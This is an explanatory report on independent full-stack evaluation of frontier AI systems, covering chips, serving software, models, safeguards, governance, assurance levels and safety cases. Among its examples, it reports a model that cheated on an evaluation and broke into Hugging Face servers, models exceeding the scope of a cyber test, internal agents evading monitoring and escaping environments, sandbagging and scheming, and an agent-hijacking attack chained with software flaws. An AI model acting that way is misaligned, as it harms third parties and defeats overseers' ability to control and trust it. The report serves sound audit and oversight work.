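# Third-party evaluation of AI systems across hardware, software and models

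## What a full-stack evaluation is and why it is proposed

A full-stack evaluation is an independent check of an AI system that covers everything the system depends on. Engineers use the word "stack" for a set of layers in which each relies on those beneath it. In a large AI system, the bottom layer is the chips and their firmware, the low-level software stored on a device to start and control it. Above them are the data centre, the serving software that runs the model and delivers its answers, the model itself, and the safeguards around the model, such as filters and monitoring. The top layer is the organisation that runs all of this and decides what to release.

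Current practice falls well short of full-stack evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessment of the most capable AI systems as of December 2025. It found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and that they looked mainly at what models could do and seldom at how companies managed risk.

OpenAI went further in November 2026, announcing that four outside groups would get access to models and records inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. METR will study alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment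 tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. As ITPro describes it, none of this work covers the chips or the data centres. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, calls the access very narrow in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### One request, from user to chip and back

Suppose someone asks an AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as write text, to find a train to Edinburgh on Friday and put it in their calendar. One such agent is ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it connects a model to a remote browser, a terminal for running code with limited network access, and connectors to outside services such as Google Drive. The path below is generic because companies differ in the details and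 publish few of them.

The request first reaches the company's product servers, which check the user's account and how many requests the user has made recently. A classifier, often a smaller model trained to recognise harmful content, scores the text. Software then adds a system prompt with standing instructions, a list of tools the model may use, and perhaps notes from earlier conversations, none of which the user sees. A router picks which of several models will answer.

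Next the inference engine, the program that runs the model, cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and groups the request with those of other users so that the chips stay busy. A large model has too many weights, the numbers it learned in training, to fit on one chip, so the engine spreads them over several. Compiled numerical code specifies which multiplications each chip performs and at what precision. Each pass through the model produces a probability for every possible next token. The engine picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again, often hundreds of times for a single answer.

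The model's finished text may be an instruction to open a web page. The browser then opens the page and its contents go into the model's next input, which is one way a stranger's text can reach the model. After some rounds, the agent writes its reply, a second classifier scores it, monitoring software stores a record, and the user reads that there is a train at 09:10. People in the company decided beforehand how strict the classifiers should be, who may alter the weights, and whether staff can use a version with fewer restrictions.

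A finding at one layer depends on assumptions about the layers below it. If a tester reports that a model refuses dangerous requests, the result holds for users only if the serving software runs that model for them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) raised the possibility of a cloud provider skimping on computation by running a weaker model than the one it advertised.

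### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use "verification", "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" loosely, so this section uses the definitions that Brundage and colleagues gave in 2026. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, for instance a stated figure for the computation used in training. Evaluation means any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. Assessment includes both. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. They add that the auditor in a frontier AI audit must be a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information.

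If a company claims that its filter stops 99% of requests for help with a weapon, an evaluator might write a thousand such requests and count how many get through. A verifier might rerun the company's own test set and get 99%, which confirms the claim even if the test set was too easy. An auditor would do some of both, ask what standard the filter ought to meet, check that the tested filter is the one in use, and state how much confidence the conclusion deserves. Despite its name, a full-stack evaluation involves a good deal of verification, especially at the bottom of the stack, where the typical question is whether the chips or the amount of computation match what the company declared.

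In a first-party evaluation, a developer assesses its own system. In a third-party evaluation, the evaluator neither built the system nor answers to those who did. Developers have better information about their systems but less credibility, while outsiders usually have more credibility but less information. Commercial pressure is part of the reason developers are less credible. Brundage and colleagues describe safety teams under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. The distinction between first-party and third-party work is not always clear. They also mention that OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems, which counts as third-party work under this definition even though the two companies compete.

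Internal and independent evaluations also inform each other. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, says that outsiders could focus mainly on analysing and verifying a company's own assessments. It adds that independent evaluation may be necessary for the riskiest systems.

### From a toolbox to a whole company

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* grew out of a workshop in April 2019. By then, dozens of organisations had published ethics principles for AI, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the organisations followed them. Brundage and colleagues proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. They collected mechanisms that could supply the evidence and grouped them under institutions, software and hardware. The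 2026 paper uses almost the same grouping for a different purpose.

| Layers of the stack | Mechanisms proposed in 2020 | What auditors would examine under the 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Third-party auditing, red teaming (structured attacks by friendly testers), rewards for reporting flaws, sharing of incidents | Governance: release decisions, incident response, safety culture, who is responsible for what |
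| Serving software, model, safeguards | Audit trails, interpretability (research into how a model reaches its outputs), privacy-preserving machine learning | Models and systems: public and internal models, filters, system prompts, user authentication |
| Chips, firmware, data centre | Secure hardware, precise measurement of computation, computing power for academics | Computing hardware: how much there is, how secure it is, how the company allocates it |

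The three groups in the 2020 paper are meant to support one another, and compute measurement is its clearest example. An auditor might notice that a company had more computing power available than it reported using on the project under audit. The gap would point to undeclared activity, which a study of the model alone would be unlikely to reveal. The paper also says that no established techniques for auditing AI existed at the time, and that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

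Several of the same people, including Miles Brundage and Yoshua Bengio, returned to the subject in January 2026. The earlier report had mostly offered tools that a willing developer could choose from. This time they examined what an outsider must check to reach a sound conclusion about a company, even one that might be hiding something. They proposed three "lenses" that a lead auditor has to combine: models and systems, computing hardware, and governance.

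Auditors can use each lens to correct what they learn from the others. Records of how a company uses its chips can reveal a large training run, or a model in internal use, that it never announced. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and under what incentives, helps an auditor judge how far to trust it. The depth of the examination depends on the confidence required, which the paper grades on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels. The paper's authors have an interest in the proposal, since they include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, which could expect more work if companies adopted it.

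### The argument from abstraction errors

The main argument for checking the whole stack is that checking only part of it can lead to what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An evaluator checks one part of a system or company, perhaps correctly, and someone then draws a conclusion about the whole. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen.

One problem with auditing a single model is portfolio blindness. A frontier developer runs many models at once: saved copies from different stages of training, research models, previews for partners, and versions adapted for single customers. An audit of the best-behaved model may leave out the riskiest. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model under evaluation went looking for secret information it could use to cheat on the test. In one instance, the model chained several methods of attack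 to run code on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Because this began in a test rather than in the product customers use, an auditor who examined only the public ChatGPT could have correctly found it well controlled and still missed the problem.

The second is configuration drift. The same weights can be safe or unsafe depending on the filters, tools, routing rules and monitoring thresholds around them, and companies change these often. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found weaknesses in OpenAI's product configuration that let malicious content go in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the configuration. This example shows that configuration matters, but it isn't evidence of drift, since OpenAI does not report that the settings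 had once been sound. Even so, a change of settings can also introduce such a weakness, and Brundage and colleagues found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to evaluate them again.

The best-documented case is of the third form, in which safe parts combine into an unsafe system. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent. Early access helped CAISI's team of cybersecurity and AI agent security specialists understand how the product fitted together, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new software vulnerabilities, which they at first judged unexploitable because of the product's other protections.

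Then they combined the flaws with agent hijacking, an attack specific to AI that gets an agent to follow instructions its user never gave. The combination worked about half the time. OpenAI writes that, under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

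This is good evidence for mixed teams. The two flaws were at first treated as ordinary software faults and judged useless to an attacker. A specialist who tested only whether the model could be hijacked might never have learned what a hijacked agent could reach. However, the 50% figure comes from OpenAI itself, and its post does not state how many attempts the rate is based on. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI identified security issues, but gives no numbers and refers readers to the companies' own posts. The attack also crossed only two neighbouring layers, the product's software and the model's behaviour. OpenAI's account does not involve a chip, so the case supports full-stack evaluation only by extrapolation.

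The fourth form is a mismatch of security boundaries. A company may guard its public service well but leave its training machines or stored weights exposed. Anyone who copied the weights could then run the model without the public service's filters. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have lost intellectual property from AI research to theft, and think other cases probably remain unknown. They do not claim that either theft included a leading model's weights, which would be the most serious case.

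These cases show that partial checks can mislead, but not how often they do. The 2026 paper says abstraction errors are not rare but gives no count. The error lies in the inference, so full-stack evaluation is not the only way to avoid it. An evaluator can either widen the check or narrow the conclusion. The statement "In this configuration, on these dates, the product resisted these attacks" contains no abstraction error, and it is much easier to establish than a claim about a whole company. But a buyer, an insurer or a regulator usually needs to know about the company, and someone who receives only narrow statements will be tempted to extrapolate from them on their own. The case for full-stack evaluation is strongest when such people have a large decision to make.

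None of the published accounts above depends on a faulty chip, so including hardware needs a further argument. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, point out that an ordinary evaluation cannot give high confidence that the result came from the model in question, or that nobody changed the model after it passed. They propose building mechanisms into chips to verify both. Hardware also matters because a company may be using undeclared computation for a model that no evaluator knows about. Much of this is still being designed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that verification of data-centre AI could be possible within a few years with serious effort. One scheme it describes would require special verification hardware in data centres and a new data centre that the parties had mutually verified.

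### Objections, and what would settle them

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sets out the industry's position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but "do not replace" them. The Forum argues that internal teams know their systems and how they were developed, while few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work on frontier models. Without technical standards, those organisations' results are also hard to compare. It adds that fully replicating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computation, and may require methods that the company cannot safely share.

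The Forum says outside evaluators can confirm a developer's internal work, test the same claims by independent methods, and provide expertise or capacity the developer lacks. It suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold.

Brundage and colleagues agree with the Forum that auditing complements internal safety work and does not replace it. They disagree about who should control the assessment: in the Forum's account, developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to be informative, while Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and adjust the scope as issues emerge. Records of past assessments could help decide between these approaches if they showed how many serious problems lay outside the scope the developer first proposed. If auditors were free to look beyond that scope and found almost none,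 that would favour the Forum's approach.

Another objection is that separate specialists would do the job for less money. A company could hire a hardware laboratory for the chips, a penetration-testing firm for the network and an AI evaluator for the model, and each would work within its own expertise. Some critics question spending money on auditors at all. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation argues that US policy should encourage businesses to hire more developers and engineers instead of more auditors and lawyers.

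Outside testing also carries risks, and every extra test adds to them. OpenAI disclosed that its models and those of another laboratory in some cases went beyond the scope of a UK AISI cyber evaluation that began on 25 July 2026. A wider evaluation therefore has to check the evaluator's own test environment as well.

Supporters of whole-company audits accept part of the point about specialists. They allow single audits to concentrate on one domain and expect lead auditors to subcontract, as long as someone combines the findings. People still disagree about how much combining the findings adds, but testing this would take fairly little work. Companies and testing firms hold records of flaws that specialists closed as harmless. A mixed team could reopen a sample, count how many become serious in combination, and record how many hours that takes. The CAISI team in effect did this with two flaws,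 and both proved serious in combination, but two flaws in one product are far too few to estimate the general rate.

The objection on cost is hardest to answer for hardware, and some of the best support for it comes from the people who proposed hardware checks. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues discussed secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that shield code and data from the rest of the machine. They warned that specialised AI chips would need fresh investment for each new design, which is expensive when generations are short. They cite a demonstration in which training a small image-recognition model inside an enclave on an ordinary processor took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data instead of 12.3, and accuracy was 90.8% instead of 92.4%. That slowdown and loss of accuracy are tolerable, but they are weak evidence of what would happen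 with a frontier model spread over thousands of accelerators. Brundage and colleagues also declined to recommend that all developers account comprehensively for their computation, because the work costs money and nobody had settled what would count as success.

Proof of which chip produced an answer is probably not worth buying for a chatbot that answers questions about parcel deliveries, but it may well be for a model whose theft or secret use could do great harm. Brundage and colleagues likewise accept lower assurance where a mistaken audit would matter less. To decide which systems need such proof, it would help to know how much a pilot slows down chips in commercial service and how much of engineers' time it takes. It would also help to count the cases in which a company served a different model from the one tested, or ran large computations it had not declared, and a cheaper check would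 have missed it. Such cases may be very rare, but they may also go unnoticed because almost nobody is in a position to look. Their absence from today's incident records is therefore weak evidence until some pilots have run.

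## Choosing the claims to check and the confidence required

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document promising, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Whoever hires that auditor still has to decide what to check and how sure the answer needs to be. The claim "our model is safe" is too vague to check, because almost any finding is compatible with it. If a tester gets the model to write malware, the company can reply that the malware was poor, that the tester used an old version, or that the filters would have caught it in the released product.

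A falsifiable claim usually specifies, before the work begins, the system version, the period, the harm and how much of it is acceptable. For example, an evaluator could disprove the claim that "between 1 June and 31 August, the filter on the public chat service let through fewer than 2% of the requests in the agreed weapons test". This claim covers much less than "our model is safe", and a long list of such claims may still omit what the buyer is worried about. It is safer to start from the decision the buyer has to make and work out which claims it depends on before considering what is easy to measure.

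Current evaluation methods are also better suited to small claims. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to get results that mean much outside the test's own settings. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds many more sources of variance. This is a problem for full-stack evaluation, which has an even wider scope, and a reason to split a big claim into parts and test each part at its own layer before drawing any conclusion about the whole.

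### A worked example

For example, the claim "the public service runs the tested model with its safeguards on" means only that the test results apply to the service people use, not that the model is safe.

The wording is vague enough for the company to evade. "The public service" could mean only the company's chat website, or also the interface that other firms build on and the copies that cloud partners host. "The tested model" could include weights that the company has compressed to lower numerical precision to save money, which it may sincerely regard as the same model. "Safeguards on" could mean that a filter is running at any threshold, or only at the one used in the test. A tighter version would be: "From 1 June to 31 August, our chat website and developer interface answered every request with the weights tested in May, at the same precision, behind the same filters at the same thresholds."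 This version splits into five sub-claims.

| Layer | Sub-claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and firmware | Only declared machines serve the public, and they run approved software | Remote attestation (a device's signed report of its hardware and loaded software) from every serving machine, matching an inventory | A machine that answers users but is missing from the inventory, or whose report lists unknown firmware |
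| Serving software | Every request goes to the declared model at the declared precision | Routing rules and build records; logged requests that give matching answers when the evaluator re-runs them on a reference copy | A rule that sends traffic to a smaller model at busy hours; answers that differ by more than numerical noise |
| Model | The weights in service are those tested in May | The same cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) for both sets of weights | Different hashes, or weights loaded from a file that nobody tested |
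| Safeguards | The tested filters act on all traffic at the tested thresholds | Harmful test requests from ordinary accounts, which the filters block at the tested rate; configuration logs | An exempt group of customers; a route to the model that bypasses the filters |
| Organisation | Nobody can change any of this without leaving a record | Access lists; a change log that matches the settings in use; interviews with engineers | An unlogged emergency change; engineers who describe a shortcut that policy forbids |

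A single item in the last column can refute the claim as worded, while much of the supporting evidence comes from samples. Suppose an evaluator re-runs *n* randomly chosen requests, and a re-run would always expose a different model. If a share *p* of traffic had gone to another model, the chance that all *n* requests would still match is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 5%, so 300 matches rule out a diversion of 1% or more with 95% confidence. On a service with 100 million requests a day, nearly a million could still be diverted daily. Sampling can't establish a claim about "every request", so either the claim should state a share, such as "at least 99%", or the evaluator needs evidence that covers every machine. The calculation also fails if the company can tell which requests the evaluator will pick.

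The word "on" in the safeguards sub-claim needs the same treatment. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, separates four levels of assurance for a safeguard. A safeguard is "present" if it exists and someone has recorded it. It is "designed" if a review has found that it works outside the model's judgement, that the model controls no path around it, and that it fails safe. It is "observed" if its measured performance meets thresholds fixed in advance, even at the pessimistic end of the statistical range. It is "verified" once an independent party has confirmed the measurements.

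A filter can fail even when its observed miss rate is below the threshold, because the pessimistic end of the confidence range must also be below it. Suppose the agreed threshold is 2% and a filter misses 5 of 500 harmful requests. The observed rate is 1%, but the upper end of a one-sided 95% range is about 2.1%, so the filter fails and remains "designed". *R-BED* requires any safeguard that a high-consequence claim relies on to reach at least "observed", and expects "verified". A company that shows a settings page to prove its filters are on has established only "present".

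### How a safety case arranges the claims

A table of sub-claims doesn't show why they are enough to support the main claim. Engineers in hazardous industries set out that reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, for instance in Goal Structuring Notation, which links goals to the reasoning and evidence that support them. They keep the case up to date from the start of development until the system is decommissioned.

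*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a scheme called Claims–Arguments–Evidence. In the worked example, the tightened claim is supported by five sub-claims, which are supported in turn by hashes, logs and test results. The argument explains why the five sub-claims are enough: a user's request passes through these layers and no others. Writing this down lets critics challenge it. For example, if a cloud partner also hosts a copy of the model behind the developer interface, the case is missing a sub-claim, however good the evidence for the other five. The case should also list the assumptions taken on trust, such as the secrecy of the keys that sign attestation reports.

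This example would be one branch of a full safety case, under a claim about harm. The type of argument used for that claim determines how much each sub-claim matters. In an inability argument, the developer says the model cannot do the harmful thing even when someone tries hard to make it. The safeguards could then fail without affecting the conclusion, but the identity of the weights is critical, since a different model might have the missing ability. If the developer instead concedes that the model could do harm and relies on filters to prevent it, the safeguards and organisation rows matter most. An evaluator with a small budget can use the type of argument to decide which checks to leave out.

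Separate branches make the case easier to keep current. For example, if the company lowers a filter threshold, the safeguards branch needs new evidence, but the hash of the weights is still valid.

Safety cases can be one-sided because the developer usually writes them, and people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that supports that conclusion. Adding a column for refuting evidence, as in the table above, is an easy partial remedy. Brundage and colleagues set out four assurance levels in their 2026 audit proposal. Auditors would check most or all of the developer's case at the second level, and every material part of it at the third. They also call for research towards a safety and security case for an entire company.

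### Choosing the adversary

A change log is good evidence about a company that makes honest mistakes, but not about one that edits its logs. Evaluators therefore need to decide whose errors or deceptions their evidence has to withstand, which they can do without accusing anyone. That decision determines which innocent or dishonest explanations of a good result they have to rule out, and so which layers of the system they must check.

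An evaluation requires the least checking when the evaluator assumes that any false claims are honest errors, such as when an engineer copies a test setting into the live service and nobody notices. Under this assumption, the company would want to know about the error, and its records may contain mistakes but not deliberate falsehoods. The evaluator can therefore take the company's word for the chips and concentrate on the serving software and the safeguards, where settings change often.

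In a negligent company, for example, a policy requires approval for every change, but staff stop asking for it when a launch is near. The company's documents then describe what should have happened, so evaluators also need to check how the organisation works in practice. To do this, evaluators interview staff, follow a sample of decisions from start to finish and repeat some of the company's own tests.

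Some cases fall between carelessness and deceit. A paper on leaderboard rankings reports that Meta tested 27 private model variants before releasing Llama 4, a claim that MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) checked. If a company tests many variants and publishes only the best score, that score may be accurate but misleading, whatever the company's motive. To rule this out, an evaluator needs a list of every variant the company tested.

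If the developer might be deliberately deceiving the evaluator, the evaluator has to check the hardware, software and models. A dishonest developer could recognise the evaluator's requests and send only those to the tested model. It could also prepare the logs and coach the staff. The evaluator therefore needs evidence from sources the developer doesn't control, such as requests from ordinary accounts, unannounced visits and whistleblowers. The evaluator also has to account for the developer's computing power, even though the claim isn't about computing power, because a hidden model would need hardware to run on.

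If a supplier is the suspected deceiver, even an honest developer's records may be wrong. A cloud provider might substitute a cheaper model, or someone might tamper with firmware before the chips arrive. The developer and the evaluator then share an interest in detecting the deception, and the most important checks become those on the chips, the firmware and the data centre.

One firm can be both developer and supplier, as a pilot in August 2026 showed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage launched in January, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave on Google's cloud. Google couldn't read the questions and AVERI couldn't read the weights. However, MINT Research points out that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. That should be acceptable to someone worried about accidental leaks,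 but someone worried about deception by Google would have to trust Google for both steps.

The model may also be the adversary. It might recognise a test and behave better than usual, or deliberately underperform to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Checking chips and hashes can't rule this out, because the right weights on the right machine can still behave differently after the test. The evaluator has to look at the model's internals and its training history. Apollo Research argues that signs of scheming, meaning covert pursuit of the model's own aims, may emerge partway through training and disappear from view before the final version. Apollo also compared checkpoints, which are saved copies from different points in training, from a run of OpenAI's o3. MINT Research reports that in one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against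 the developer's preferences 87% of the time, and an earlier one 40%. This suggests that results from one checkpoint may not hold for another. It isn't evidence that scheming vanishes before release, because the tendency grew over time and Apollo had given the checkpoints extra training for the experiment.

A model working as an agent inside the company can affect other layers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites recent incidents in which internal models evaded monitoring and escaped their closed environments. If an agent can edit routing rules or logs, the evaluator has to be almost as wary of those records as if the developer were lying, even when everyone at the company is honest. Charnock and colleagues therefore want outside evaluators to examine how companies monitor their internal agents and what those agents are allowed to do, as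 well as the models' alignment.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues included the choice of adversary in their scale. Audits at the two lower AI Assurance Levels (AALs) mostly catch mistakes and carelessness, while audits at the upper two also address deliberate deception. A level indicates confidence in the auditor's conclusion, which may be unfavourable, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. In the table, grey-box access means access to some of a system's internals, and white-box access means access to the weights and everything else. Each level includes the access given at lower levels.

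| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several model versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Grey-box access to key systems; safety documents; records of computing use; staff interviews | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed compute accounting; any decision or relevant employee | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; deployment settings; short-notice visits to facilities |
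| Methods | Private tests; limited simulated attacks; document review | Repeating some internal tests; targeted attacks; matching audited to deployed models | Continuous monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware attestation; destructive tests on sample chips; unannounced inspections; several independent teams |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic safeguard failures | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in sampled areas | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
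| Cannot detect | Abilities that need skilled probing; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware supply chains | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| Who audits | One organisation or a small team | Accredited organisations, perhaps with specialist subcontractors | Several accredited auditors, with payment from a source other than the company | Accredited lead auditors and subcontractors, probably with government involvement |
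| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Achievable, with early pilots done | Early to mid-2026, given investment | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 if large investments begin soon | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 on the same condition |

The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. They may help a buyer tell a six-figure project from a seven-figure one, but they are too imprecise for setting a budget. The higher levels also take more of the audited company's staff time.

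Auditors see records of how the company allocated its computing power from AAL-2 and detailed compute accounting at AAL-3, but full hardware verification, with attestation and physical tests of chips, comes only at AAL-4. The chips row of the worked example therefore rests at least partly on trust in any audit below AAL-4. A buyer whose main worry is a dishonest cloud supplier needs these hardware checks but may not need the several rival audit teams that AAL-4 also includes. Such a buyer could ask for attestation of a single service, provided that nobody presents the result as AAL-4 assurance about the company. The August pilot did less than this, since its attestation covered one machine running the evaluation and not a service open to users.

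In the worked example, an AAL-1 auditor could write that three weeks of queries found no sign of a different model, and that the company says its filters were on. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that a statistical comparison matched the audited model to the deployed one and that sampled change records were in order. An AAL-3 auditor could report on monitoring throughout the summer, assuming that the monitoring worked. Only an AAL-4 conclusion would be meant to hold against a company or supplier determined to cheat.

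Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They accept that a very sceptical party wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high, and they intend AAL-4 for cases such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

### Readiness since January 2026

In January, The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* described AAL-1 as roughly where outside testing stood. AAL-2 was expected to become feasible by about mid-year if auditors and companies invested in protecting intellectual property and in standard methods.

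Evaluators have since gained deeper access. In March, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days inside OpenAI working on the Hugging Face incident. Both engagements gave more access to internal systems or staff than AAL-1 does, but they were far shorter and narrower than an AAL-2 audit. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators at OpenAI couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. According to MINT Research, the agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

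The AVERI pilot made real progress on intellectual property. It used a commercial product, whereas a 2024 demonstration had used GPT-2, a small and long-outdated model. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the model "frontier class", although it was the fastest and cheapest of its family and the evaluation fitted on one chip. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation with its own prompts, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, which makes the software that managed the exchange. NVIDIA's measurements show that the enclave slowed the computation by less than 5%. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. However, AVERI had to accept that some of Google's code would go uninspected. Standard methods show less sign of progress, and NPR still found evaluators working without a uniform set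 of rules.

AAL-2 looks late, or at least unproven, because mid-2026 has passed and each of these engagements matches only part of AAL-2's description. None of the accounts includes a revised date.

AAL-3 looks unlikely by early 2027, but the commitments that followed the summer's incidents could meet some of its requirements. Anthropic's chief executive has promised an ongoing arrangement for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive has also promised to host them. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Embedded evaluators working this way would provide the long engagement and much of the access to staff that AAL-3 requires. AAL-3 also requires white-box access to all models and reliable compute accounting. As Charnock and colleagues describe them,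 the promises do not specifically include either.

The late-2027 date for AAL-4 depended on large investments starting soon. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) still recommends that the United States speed up the development of verification technology. This is weak evidence of underinvestment, since advocates rarely say funding is sufficient. The technical record is stronger evidence, because the team behind the August pilot has an encrypted evaluation spread over several machines as its next milestone, while AAL-4 requires tamper-evident records across a company's whole infrastructure.

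## Checking the chips and their firmware

Below AAL-4, auditors largely take the chips on trust. Most chips used in frontier AI are accelerators, which are processors built for the large parallel calculations that models need. Many of these are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA. The data-centre industry already does some checks on them routinely, mainly because buyers wanted protection against hackers. Other checks, such as cutting open a sample of chips for an AI auditor, are still proposals.

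### What can be wrong with an accelerator

A design flaw, whether a mistake or a function the designer secretly added, is present in every copy of a chip. Tampering usually affects fewer chips. Someone at the factory could change the circuitry, and someone along the delivery route could swap a chip or add a component to the board. Firmware is easier to alter than silicon because manufacturers design it to accept updates. One malicious update could reach thousands of machines overnight. An attacker who controls the firmware beneath a model might be able to copy the model's weights.

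A chip can also go wrong without anyone interfering with it. Silent data corruption occurs when a processor returns a wrong result without raising an error. Facebook, now Meta, began investigating this in 2018. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that the company's engineers had identified hundreds of affected CPUs, the general-purpose processors in its servers. Random events such as radiation can cause these errors, but the engineers found that some were repeatable and came from the device itself. Error-correcting codes reduce errors in a processor's memory, but not all other parts have similar protection.

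Few rates of silent errors have been published. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper about how computers save data reliably, cites Meta's finding that about 1 in 1,000 machines was affected, and an expected rate of one silent error every one to two weeks in a large training run. Failures that people notice are far more common. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 NVIDIA GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If the 1-in-1,000 rate held for that cluster, and each machine contained eight GPUs, about two of its 2,048 machines would have been prone to silent errors. This estimate is rough because the rate describes Meta's fleet, not accelerators in particular.

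Simulations give a better idea of what the errors look like. For *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), researchers injected faults into the logic gates of a simulated production-class GPU, using more than three million simulator hours. Some faults turned a result into zero, infinity or an invalid number. Others flipped bits, usually more than one at a time, so an evaluator who tests a system's tolerance by flipping single bits would be testing the less common case. Evaluators can't use the study to estimate how often chips in service fail.

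Faulty chips can also mislead an evaluator who is looking for something else. In the previous section's worked example, the evaluator re-ran logged requests and treated answers that differed from the log as a sign that the company had served a different model. A chip that multiplies wrongly could produce the same mismatch. Repeating the request on several machines usually distinguishes the two, because a fault stays with one device, while a substituted model would probably be running on many. Operators can also test for faults directly by giving every machine calculations with known answers.

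### Reviewing the design and the firmware

Engineers describe a chip's logic in register-transfer level (RTL) code, and firmware has source code too. An outside reviewer who reads both can look for flaws present in every copy of a chip, including deliberate ones. Inspecting finished chips is a poor way to find these flaws, because a chip built from a flawed design still matches that design.

The best-established scheme for such reviews is the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme, launched in 2023 by the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body whose members share designs for data-centre hardware. *The OCP Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) Program* lists GPUs among the devices found in modern data centres and explains that buyers need assurance about where firmware comes from and how good the code is.

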